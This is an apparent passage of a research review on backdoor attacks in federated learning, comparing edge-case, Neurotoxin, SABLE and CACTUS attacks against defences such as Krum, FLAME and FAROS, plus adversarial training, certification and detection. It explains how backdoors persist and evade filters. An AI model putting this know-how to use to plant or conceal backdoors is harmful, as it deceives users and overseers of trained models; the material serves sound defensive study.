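Honest clients with rare data could help the defender, if the server used their updates, because their correct labels contradict the attacker's. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the rare inputs between the attacker and a few honest clients, who had the correct labels. The honest clients' share was 0%, 50% or 90%. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as this share grew, probably because the honest clients' training erases the backdoor.

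The attack was still fairly strong even when there were as many correct labels as false ones. This surprised one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues, who wondered whether how the examples were spread across clients could explain it.

It probably can, because the attacker takes part on a schedule while honest clients wait for the server to pick them. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the attacker trains on its examples once every ten rounds, but each honest client takes part only once every 20 rounds on average. The model therefore meets the false labels twice as often as the correct ones. In general, if the attacker holds a share *p* of the rare inputs and attacks every *r* rounds, and the server picks *m* of *K* clients per round, then

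false labels seen / correct labels seen = p / ((1 − p) × r × m / K)

The table applies this to the settings in the paper.

| Task | Honest clients hold half | Honest clients hold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Digits | 11 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 25 | 2.8 |
| Tweets | 19 | 2.2 |

The model saw clearly more correct labels than false ones only for CIFAR-10, when honest clients held 90% of the plane images. This estimate is rough because it ignores how the server averages the updates, but it suggests that false labels outnumbered correct ones under the even split. The attack weakened even where false labels were still in the majority, which suggests that a fairly small number of correct examples can weaken a backdoor considerably.

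The attack may also have weakened because moving planes from the attacker to honest clients leaves the attacker with fewer examples, and an attack with too few rare inputs is weak even without opposing examples. The Athens task seems to avoid this problem, because Wang and colleagues gave honest clients new sentences instead of taking sentences from the attacker. They spread 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a sentence with the same beginning as the attacker's, but a flattering last word, at random over 80,000 clients. With ten clients per round, the honest clients in ten rounds would hold about 50 or 90 flattering copies, compared with the attacker's 100 unflattering ones. The backdoor weakened in this task too, which supports the view that honest training erases it.

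### Rarity or absence

These experiments vary who holds the rare inputs, but not how rare the inputs are. The target set contains the same planes whether honest clients hold none of them or most of them. The results directly support the claim that an attack works better when honest clients lack correct examples of its targets, which can happen even when the targets are not unusual inputs.

A direct test would use only inputs absent from the honest clients' data and vary how unusual they are. For example, an experimenter could remove all the white cars from the honest clients' share of CIFAR-10, give them to the attacker with a false label, and compare the result with the attack on Southwest planes. If both backdoors worked equally well, absence from the honest data would be enough for the attack to succeed. Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

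Some evidence suggests that these backdoors work because their target inputs are absent from the normal training data. Unrelated inputs, such as photographs given to a digit classifier, should also work as targets, and the main reason to avoid them is that nobody would use a digit classifier on photographs. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) reports an attack that uses out-of-distribution data, gets past leading defences and keeps main-task accuracy high.

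Such data may leave other traces, though. The same paper found that the data noticeably shift the running averages stored in batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. Its proposed defence, BNGuard, uses this shift to find malicious updates. A server could not have run this check in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because they had removed these layers from their CIFAR-10 network, since such layers can lower accuracy in federated learning.

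Data poisoning failed in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, even though no honest client in their main set-up had a picture with the target feature, such as racing stripes. This suggests that a feature's absence from honest clients' data may not be enough for data poisoning to work. One possible explanation is that a striped car still looks much like any other car, so the model learns to recognise it from correctly labelled ordinary cars. A Southwest plane would then be easier to attack because it differs more from the planes in CIFAR-10.

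Another explanation, unrelated to rarity, is Wang and colleagues' suggestion that earlier data-poisoning attacks did poorly because the attacker's data contained too few target examples. Their own attacker had hundreds of plane photographs and also took part every ten rounds. The number of examples, the schedule and the type of target all differed between the two studies, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

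Most of the effect that these experiments can detect probably comes from the backdoor inputs being absent from honest data, with rarity helping mainly by making that absence likely. How unusual the inputs look may also matter, but nobody can tell how much from these tests.

In a large system, some honest clients will have even rare inputs. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 shows a Southwest plane and each client holds 250 photographs. Two hundred clients would probably have no such photograph between them, while a million clients would have about 2,500. At most 0.25% of the million clients would hold one. In the experiment with an even split, the figure was about 2%, and the backdoor still worked fairly well. For an attacker who can take part often enough, inputs that rare may be almost as useful as inputs that no honest client has.

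## Later experiments with newer defences and realistic numbers of attackers

The attacker in the 2020 experiments usually attacked again every ten rounds, which gave honest clients little time to repair the model. A real attacker may lose access to the hacked phones, or the server may never select them again. The practical danger of edge-case backdoors therefore depends on how long they last without further attacks and how many clients an attacker can control. Since 2020, researchers have built new defences and tested some of them against edge-case attacks.

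### How long a backdoor lasts

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues introduced the lifespan of a backdoor. Let *t* count the rounds since the attacker left, let α(*t*) be the attack success rate in round *t*, and let κ be a threshold, usually 50%. Then

lifespan = the largest t for which α(t) > κ

They describe the lifespan as the first round in which the success rate falls below the threshold, which differs slightly from their formula. If the rate is 70%, 45%, 55% and 30% in the first four rounds, the formula gives 3 and the description gives 2.

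A backdoor's lifespan depends on both how strong it is when the attacker leaves and how fast it fades. A backdoor with a success rate of 48% at that point has a lifespan of 0, even if the rate never falls further.

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack, Neurotoxin, in which the malicious client changes only weights that honest clients seldom change. They compared it with an ordinary backdoor attack on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The server clipped all updates, using the tightest bound that did not harm honest training. One of the ten clients was malicious in each of 40 to 100 consecutive rounds. Two sets of trigger phrases used common words, while the third contained place names and included the rarer phrase about roads in Athens. The table gives the backdoors' lifespans in rounds.

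| Rounds of attack | Ordinary attack: common set 1 | Ordinary attack: common set 2 | Ordinary attack: rarer set | Neurotoxin: common set 1 | Neurotoxin: common set 2 | Neurotoxin: rarer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 67 | 70 | 54 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 | 110 | 105 | 147 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 | 235 | 173 | 173 |

Under the ordinary attack, the rarer phrases always lasted longest, by a single round after 40 rounds of attack and by much more after longer attacks. This fits the idea that honest clients are slow to undo a backdoor when their own data rarely contain its trigger. Under Neurotoxin, the rarer phrases lasted longest in only two of the four comparisons, and after 40 rounds of attack they faded first. Rare phrases may help less when the attack already avoids the weights that honest clients change. However, these results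 come from only three sets of phrases, which differ in subject as well as in rarity.

In the image experiments, the base-case attack relabelled ordinary images of one class. With the ordinary method, the backdoor had a lifespan of 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so honest clients hold about a tenth as many images of the targeted class. Because the relabelled images were ordinary in both cases, a shortage of correct examples may be enough to make a backdoor last. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap. The edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-100 faded so slowly that Zhang and colleagues could not measure its lifespan.

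They also tested weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, which cut the backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 for the ordinary attack and from 70 to 41 for Neurotoxin. Their explanation is that honest updates already disturb the weights that an ordinary backdoor uses, so extra noise changes less there than in weights that honest clients leave alone. However, this test used one of the common trigger sets, so the figures do not show how noise affects a backdoor on rare inputs.

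Backdoors also seem to last longer in larger models. The same backdoors lasted much longer in GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, than in the smaller network. This agrees with the earlier evidence that spare capacity helps the attacker, although the two models also differed in design and in when the attack began.

*BackFed*, the 2025 benchmark, raises two problems with these results. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so the lifespans they reported may partly measure how long a model retains particular examples. Neurotoxin's advantage also depended on the malicious clients sharing one dataset. When each had its own data, their updates avoided different weights and together overlapped more with the weights that honest clients use.

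### Edge-case and patch attacks under the same conditions

The 2020 paper and its successors used different networks, schedules and numbers of attackers, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackFed* runs several attacks under one protocol. The attacker controls 10% of the clients and poisons their data whenever the server picks them. The attack starts on a model that already works and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training.

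In each round, the server picks ten of 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, edge-case | FEMNIST, patch | FEMNIST, edge-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
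| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Coordinate median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the edge-case attack did worse than the patch with no defence and under every rule except Krum, so rarity does not generally make a backdoor easier to plant. The patch may be easier for the network to learn because it looks the same in every image, while photographs of planes vary.

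On FEMNIST, the edge-case attack was usually stronger, and the difference under Krum was very large. One reason may be that the unusual Swedish 7s look like 1s, so a model easily learns to label them as 1s. The detection figures suggest that the poisoned updates were also hard to tell from honest ones.

*BackFed* tests Multi-Krum as a detector and tells the server how many malicious updates each round contains, which a real server would not know. The server then removes that many updates. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26.3% of the malicious updates in the patch attack but only 2.1% in the edge-case attack. Removing updates at random would have caught roughly 10%, so the edge-case updates must have looked more typical than many honest ones.

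On CIFAR-10, however, Multi-Krum caught 83.5% of the edge-case updates, and the attack's success rate fell to 35.4% according to the paper's table, though its text gives a figure below 20%. In this benchmark's edge-case attack, the attackers poisoned only their data. The stronger attackers of 2020 also kept their updates short, so the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results do not refute the claim that model poisoning with rare inputs gets past Krum and Multi-Krum.

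The two rules that look best against edge-case attacks on CIFAR-10 can make a model too inaccurate to be much use. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that attackers act alike. Robust Learning Rate uses the sign of each client's change to a weight, and can reverse the server's step for that weight. On FEMNIST without an attack, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 27.9% with Robust Learning Rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

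The lifespans depend heavily on the threshold. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the patch 48. On CIFAR-10 they lasted 0 and 263 rounds, but the edge-case backdoor's success rate was only 46.6% at the end of the attack, just below the threshold, so its lifespan of 0 doesn't measure how fast it faded. Under Robust Learning Rate, the CIFAR-10 edge-case backdoor had a success rate of 2.8% near the end of the attack but a lifespan of 133 rounds, so its success rate must have risen again after the attackers left.

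*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a survey with its own benchmark, by a different team from Neurotoxin's. It covers an even wider range, combining 15 attacks, including edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin, with 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of difference between clients, for a total of 2,040 settings. By its classification, ten of the 17 defences, including Krum, the coordinate median, the trimmed mean and RFA, assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

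They also note that defences mainly address clients with different mixtures of labels or amounts of data, and that researchers have paid less attention to clients whose inputs look different. An honest client with pictures of Southwest planes, for example, may have the same labels as other clients but unusual images. A defence can therefore do well in a simulation that varies only the labels and still exclude such clients.

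### Filters built since 2020

FLAME, a defence from 2022, groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 test, it caught only 7.0% of the malicious edge-case updates, and 2.6% of the updates it discarded were malicious. Rounds with at least one attacker had about 15% malicious updates on average, so discarding at random would have done better. The edge-case success rate rose from 46.6% without a defence to 58.0% with FLAME, perhaps because the server discarded honest updates that would have weakened the backdoor.

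With BackdoorIndicator, from 2024, the server uses out-of-distribution data to add its own task to the shared model, then checks how each returned model performs on that task. In the same test, it flagged 99.2% of the malicious edge-case updates, and the attack's success rate fell to 24.4%. But only 13.6% of the updates it flagged were malicious, about the same share as if it had flagged every update. In rounds without an attacker, it flagged 99.1% of the honest updates. *BackFed* tests both defences under conditions that their designers did not choose, so they may work better with other settings.

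*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result, using a defence that builds on an earlier one called Scope.

1. The server normalises the updates and measures how much their directions vary.
2. It raises the size of each number in an update to a power φ, keeping its sign. If two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, the first is nine times the second, but with φ = 2 it becomes 81 times the second.
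3. It finds a core group of updates that are close to each other, and averages them to get a centre.
4. It keeps a fixed number of updates nearest to that centre and averages their original versions.

The power exaggerates the few large changes that a backdoor may require. Scope uses a fixed φ, while FAROS adjusts it in every round:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) × exp(−kD)

Here *D* measures how much the directions vary, and *k* sets how quickly φ changes with *D*. When the updates nearly agree, φ is large because a hidden attack would have to be subtle. As they vary more, φ falls towards 1, because exaggerating differences could then make honest clients look malicious.

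Hu and colleagues tested this on the model-poisoning version of the 2020 attack, in which the malicious client keeps its update close to the shared model. They simulated 200 clients, with 20 taking part in each round.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Handwritten digits: accuracy | Handwritten digits: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88.17% | 63.65% | 99.11% | 88.37% |
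| Multi-Krum | 85.91% | 56.71% | 97.41% | 29.97% |
| Clipping with weak noise | 72.11% | 15.75% | 98.65% | 85.02% |
| Scope | 85.12% | 5.12% | 98.41% | 16.12% |
| FAROS | 85.87% | 2.67% | 98.83% | 3.78% |

The first three rows largely confirm the 2020 finding. Multi-Krum barely weakened the attack on photographs, and weak noise either failed or lowered accuracy by 16 points. The last two rows show that a server can greatly weaken this attack with only a small loss of overall accuracy.

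How much FAROS adds to Scope is less certain. The paper's table gives success rates of 2.67% and 3.78% for FAROS and 16.12% for Scope on digits, but its text gives 4.67%, 5.78% and 6.12%. By the figures in the text, the two defences are less than half a percentage point apart. Each of FAROS's two new components also did worse than Scope when used alone against this attack.

Hu and colleagues do not state what share of the clients was malicious, and refer to the Scope paper for the remaining settings. They also did not measure accuracy for honest clients with rare data. FAROS keeps the updates nearest to a central group, so it could exclude those clients much as Krum did in the 2020 experiments, and a low attack success rate would not show whether this had happened.

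### Natural triggers and many attackers

Herath and colleagues used SABLE, the 2026 attack that adds sunglasses to faces or a blue cap above stop signs, to test whether natural-looking triggers get past defences. Its training makes the network represent images with and without the trigger differently, while keeping the malicious update close to the shared model. For comparison, they ran a simpler attack on the same edited images. The face task classifies photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, by hair colour, with four classes. The sign task uses German traffic signs.

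| Aggregation rule | Faces: simple attack | Faces: SABLE | Signs: simple attack | Signs: SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

The face results are for ResNet-18, one of two networks tested. In these results, SABLE's main advantage was under Multi-Krum and FilterFL, a 2025 defence that tries to extract what each update has added to the model's knowledge. Under Multi-Krum, however, the attack reduced accuracy on clean faces to 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only honest clients took part.

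Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches underestimate the threat from natural triggers. But both attacks in their table use natural triggers, so the experiments do not compare the two kinds of trigger. The table supports a different conclusion, that a better training method helps the attacker. It has no baseline for how often a clean model wrongly labels people in sunglasses as having black hair.

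The number of attackers also limits these results. The paper's introduction mentions 10–20% malicious clients, but in the experiments above, two of the eight clients (25%) were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. In a separate test with ten clients, the attack grew steadily stronger as the malicious share rose from 10% to 40%, and at 40% it reached 100% success under all three rules tested. By contrast, in 2020 Wang and colleagues reported success with 0.5–1% of clients malicious.

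In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied semantic backdoors in decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each participant, or node, exchanges models with its neighbours and combines them itself, so a backdoor has to spread through the network. In their attack, a malicious node adds a natural trigger, such as a cough in a recording of the word "stop", and trains the model to associate the resulting change in its internal values with the target class. All training examples keep their correct labels.

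In the main tests, three of ten nodes were malicious and training lasted 20 rounds. The attack's average success rate across nine aggregation rules was 51.2% on speech, 71.1% on text, 25.7% on tables of device behaviour and 20.3% on faces with sunglasses. On speech, the success rate was above 85% under five rules, including plain averaging and FLAME, and below 2% under the other four, which included Krum and Multi-Krum.

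Feng and Stiller then varied the number of attackers and the size of the network in the speech task.

| Malicious nodes | All nodes | Share malicious | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 81.6% |
| 7 | 10 | 70% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 33.7% |
| 15 | 50 | 30% | 6.0% |

The attack had almost no effect when one node in ten was malicious. It also weakened as the network grew, even though the malicious share stayed at 30%. Network size mattered less for the device data, where attack success was still 30.05% with 50 nodes. Feng and Stiller suggest that larger models diverge more between nodes, which makes it harder for a backdoor to spread.

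They also limited the length of the malicious updates to make the attack less conspicuous. This raised the attack's success rate under Krum from 0.46% to 34.10%, but reduced it to 0.70% or less under every other rule. An attacker who does not know which rule the other nodes use would have to guess whether limiting the length would help.

Feng and Stiller also ran SABLE on the face task, with a similar network, the same kind of trigger and a slightly larger malicious share than in the original paper. It succeeded 4.3% of the time under plain averaging, compared with 81.3% in the experiments by Herath and colleagues. The drop could be due to the short training, which lasted only 20 rounds, or to the use of triggers that preserve the true label, since SABLE normally relies on false labels. A success rate from one simulation is a poor guide to what the same attack would achieve in another.

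### How many clients an attacker could control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues asked which attacks are plausible in production. They distinguished two kinds of system. In cross-device learning, thousands to billions of phones or other devices take part, and the server picks a small fraction of them in each round. In cross-silo learning, up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, take part in every round.

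For cross-device learning, they consider two attackers realistic. One changes the data on compromised devices without seeing the model, and might control up to 0.1% of clients. The other breaks into devices and alters the updates directly, which is much harder, so they put the limit at about 0.01%. Earlier research on attacks that lower general accuracy assumed that attackers controlled 20–50% of clients.

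The argument for the lower figure is mainly about cost. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a network of hacked phones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and keep the code compatible with an app that changes often. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 0.01% of them would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million for the devices alone. Controlling 1% would take ten million phones and $250 million. Someone with that many hacked phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

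These limits depend on the size of the system. In a cross-device system with 10,000 clients, 1% is 100 phones, which would cost about $2,500. In a cross-silo system with 100 hospitals, one dishonest hospital is 1% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there because the members are bound by contracts and professionals maintain their software. That is a reasonable argument about motives and security, but it doesn't limit the attacker's share to 0.01%.

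The experiments used between 1,000 and 34,000 clients in the cross-device setting and tested only untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. With plain averaging, accuracy changed as follows.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
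| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from this evidence that plain averaging is highly robust. That seems fair for data poisoning, but it is hard to call averaging highly robust to model poisoning when it lost nine or ten points on two of the three datasets, even if the model still works. The results for simple defences are stronger. With existing robust rules and 1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model about as well as more complicated methods.

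They also recommend limiting how much data each client may contribute, because more mislabelled data produces a larger malicious update. This might also weaken edge-case data poisoning, because the attacker in the 2020 plane experiment used 784 mislabelled images, while an average honest client had 250 images in total. None of these studies tested such a limit on rare inputs.

### Rare inputs at realistic scale

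Zhang and colleagues replied in the Neurotoxin paper that they study backdoors, whereas the claim that poisoning is ineffective rests mainly on untargeted attacks. The reply is sound with respect to success rates. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on all inputs works against every honest client in every round. Few honest clients hold examples that counteract an edge-case backdoor, so a much weaker attack might succeed. However, the estimates of how many devices an attacker can control still apply, because they do not depend on the attacker's aim.

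These estimates are far below the shares in most backdoor experiments. If clients have equal weight and the server picks them at random, the attackers' share of clients is, on average, also their share of the updates.

| Experiment or estimate | Malicious share of updates during the attack |
|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues: limit for model poisoning | 0.01% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues: limit for data poisoning | 0.1% |
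| Wang and colleagues: planes, attack every 100th round | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues: planes, usual schedule | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues: most Neurotoxin tests | 10% |
| *BackFed* | 10% |
| Herath and colleagues: main tests | 25% |
| Feng and Stiller: main tests | 30% |

The malicious share of updates in Neurotoxin's experiments looks much smaller when averaged over the whole of training. In one test with 100 clients per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious, or 0.05%, and the backdoor still had a lifespan of 154 rounds. But the attacker had one client in each of the 150 rounds in which it was active. If clients were selected at random from a population that is 0.1% malicious, about 9.5% of rounds of that size would include at least one attacker. The chance of that happening in even 40 rounds in a row is around 10⁻⁴¹.

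The slowest attack schedule from 2020 is more informative. It had one attack every 100 rounds, which matches the realistic limit for data poisoning but is ten times the limit for model poisoning, the form of attack that got past Krum. Wang and colleagues reported that infrequent attacks gradually succeeded if training went on long enough, though their simulation had only 200 clients.

Clipping limits how far each update can move the model, so the effect of a smaller share of malicious updates is easy to calculate. On the usual schedule of 2020, with 1% of updates malicious, the plane attack could move the model by at most 10 over 500 rounds. Moving it that far would take 5,000 rounds with 0.1% and 50,000 with 0.01%. These figures only compare speeds and do not prove that the attack would fail, because a backdoor might need much less than the full distance.

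Without clipping, model replacement can turn the global model into the attacker's backdoored model in one round. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deployed applications used only plain averaging, and cited systems such as Gboard, Apple's Siri and the credit models of the Chinese bank WeBank. Two of the four researchers worked at Google. Plain averaging takes little computation. In their CIFAR-10 comparison with 1,000 clients, it reached 86.6% accuracy, as did norm clipping and the trimmed mean, while Krum reached 46.9%.

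Zhang and colleagues add that deployed systems do not use defences that inspect individual updates, because such defences are incompatible with secure aggregation. This rules out FLAME and FAROS, at least in their ordinary forms. Clipping updates on the devices would still limit an attacker who only poisons data, but not one who has broken into a phone.

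## Experiments on adversarial robustness and on backdoors that no one planted

The federated defences described so far limit or filter the clients' updates. Another option is to train the model to resist adversarial examples, which might also help it resist backdoors, since Wang and colleagues' theorem links the two. Manoj and Blum saw this happen on handwritten digits, but other experiments, all with ordinary rather than federated training, gave mixed results.

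### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one normally and one adversarially. They used a clean-label attack, in which every label stays correct. The attacker stamps a small patch on some training images of one class, such as 7s. The network can learn the patch as an extra sign of a 7, and the attacker later adds it to other digits so that the network classifies them as 7s. In the main tests, 5% of the training images had the patch.

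| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the gap was even wider, 15.2% against 88.9%.

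Weng and colleagues think that adversarial training makes a network ignore cues that small changes can erase and rely on sturdier ones. On CIFAR-10, the training altered each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Changes that small can erase faint textures but not a bright patch, so the patch becomes one of the more reliable cues left. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that the evidence for this is only qualitative. Robustness may not be the whole cause, either. When Weng and colleagues added denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network and trained it normally, the backdoor attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, even though the network was not robust and still got every adversarial example wrong.

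Manoj and Blum used the same digits and the same limit on changes, 0.3 per pixel, but their backdoor almost never survived adversarial training. Their poisoned images had false labels, and their trigger was faint enough to fall within the limit, so the training could add the trigger to correctly labelled digits. Weng and colleagues used only correct labels, and their patch almost certainly exceeded the limit, since on 93.4% of images the network withstood the worst change that a search within the limit could find.

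The clean-label attack also evaded filters. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of all images puts the patch on half of the target class. About 50% of the images that spectral signatures removed had the patch, which is no better than removing images from that class at random. For a false-label attack on a normally trained network, the figure was 82%. The two attacks differ in both labels and training method, so this comparison does not show how much adversarial training contributed.

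Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from the finished model, worked better after adversarial training. Weng and colleagues used it to repair CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger was a complicated watermark. The attack success rate fell to 1.2% for the adversarially trained network and 39.3% for the normal one, though again the two attacks differed in their labels. An attacker who controls the training code can evade this defence by training the model for robustness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, trained an ImageNet network to resist the kind of small patch that Neural Cleanse looks for, while keeping their own trigger. The smallest patch that Neural Cleanse could find was larger than in a clean network, so the model looked safe. The backdoor still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

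### Which triggers adversarial training removes

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the kind and size of the change that the network learns to resist. Besides changing colour values, they tried spatial adversarial training, which distorts the image by moving pixels slightly. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two triggers, a small checkerboard patch on correctly labelled images and a faint cartoon cat blended into the whole picture.

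| Trigger | Changes used in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Colour values, up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Colour values, up to 16/255 | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Patch | Slight movement of pixels | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Faint cartoon | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint cartoon | Colour values, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

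The patch attack grew stronger as the limit on colour changes rose to 12/255, which agrees with Weng and colleagues, but it failed at 16/255. Moving pixels broke up the patch and reduced accuracy much less, but it did little against the cartoon, which still worked about 80% of the time. Random distortion was much less effective than adversarial distortion, and at about the same clean accuracy it left the patch with a success rate of 45%.

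The cartoon result is surprising because the trigger was larger than the changes used in training. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues state that the cartoon made up 10% of the blended image, so it could shift a colour value by up to 25 levels, while the training covered changes of only up to 4 levels. Adversarial training can therefore remove a trigger larger than the changes it covers, although neither theory nor these experiments establish when it will.

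A defender does not know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined colour changes with pixel movement in adversarial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, which now included patches on falsely labelled images, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost 20 points. They also designed an attack to get past adversarial training. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, but this is weak reassurance because it succeeded at most 49% of the time against normal training.

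*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* states the general observation of this literature that models made robust to certain adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks".

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) bases this on five earlier papers, including the one by Weng and colleagues. The qualifier "certain" is needed because Gao and colleagues found that the effect can reverse depending on the type of trigger and the size of the change.

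### Why the theorem allows both results

The theorem derives backdoors from adversarial examples and not the reverse, so it guarantees nothing about robust models. It also does not determine which weights training reaches; these experiments measure that.

The adversarially trained networks still had many adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, but only 48.9% after a search for small changes that would cause errors. For about 30% of images, a small change turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the theorem's starting assumption still held. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review recommended narrowing the claim of a general trade-off to say that robust models use different features and are therefore more likely to learn triggers that always appear with the same class.

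### What a certificate covers

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find a harmful change that the training missed. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. For a given input *x*, the defender proves that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Such a certificate rules out a trigger if adding it changes the input by no more than ε. Weng and colleagues also tested a certified training method, which tracks the range of outputs that a range of pixel values can produce. On MNIST, it certified 84.1% of test images, but the success rate of the patch attack rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. At least roughly three quarters of the images must therefore have been certified and still received the attacker's label once the patch was added. The certificates were still correct, because the patch changed the images by more than ε.

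Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that certification does not work against semantic backdoors. A photograph of a Southwest plane is not a slightly altered version of a clean image, so there is no clean *x* from which to measure its distance. A certificate for the photograph would guarantee only that slightly altered copies get the same label, even if that label is wrong.

Raising ε would not help. An ε large enough to cover the distance from an ordinary plane to a Southwest plane would probably also cover the distance to many trucks, and the model would then have to give planes and trucks the same label. Even small changes should sometimes alter the label, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues still describe certification as a guarantee for a restricted family of triggers, such as local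 patches.

Experiments by Berta and colleagues support this for adversarial training. In one test, they poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with a different group of foreign images. Normally trained models gave the foreign images the attacker's label 86% of the time, and adversarially trained models did so 70% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 93% to 80%, so adversarial training seems to have made the models somewhat worse on both kinds of image without removing the backdoors.

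### Mystery shopping for semantic backdoors

Berta and colleagues mainly wanted to detect such backdoors. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a company. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own models for comparison.

1. It trains some clean models that differ only in their random starting points, and some poisoned ones with backdoors of its own choosing.
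2. It shows the same probe images to the company's model and to each clean model, and compares their class scores.
3. It takes the median distance between the company's model and the clean ones.
4. If this distance is above a threshold, it flags the model. It sets the threshold where clean and poisoned models in its own pool separate best.

If *z₁* and *z₂* are the two models' lists of class scores for an image, the distance for that image is

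1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

This is 0 when the scores have the same proportions. In the preferred version, the distance between two models is the standard deviation of these values over all probe images.

The probes can be ordinary test photographs, adversarial examples or "inverted" images, which the authority generates from the company's model. The model must confidently give an inverted image a certain label, while its internal representation of the image must differ from those of ordinary members of that class. For one model whose "horse" class also contained fruit and vegetables, the method generated fruit-like images that the model labelled "horse". The authority does not have to guess the backdoor in advance.

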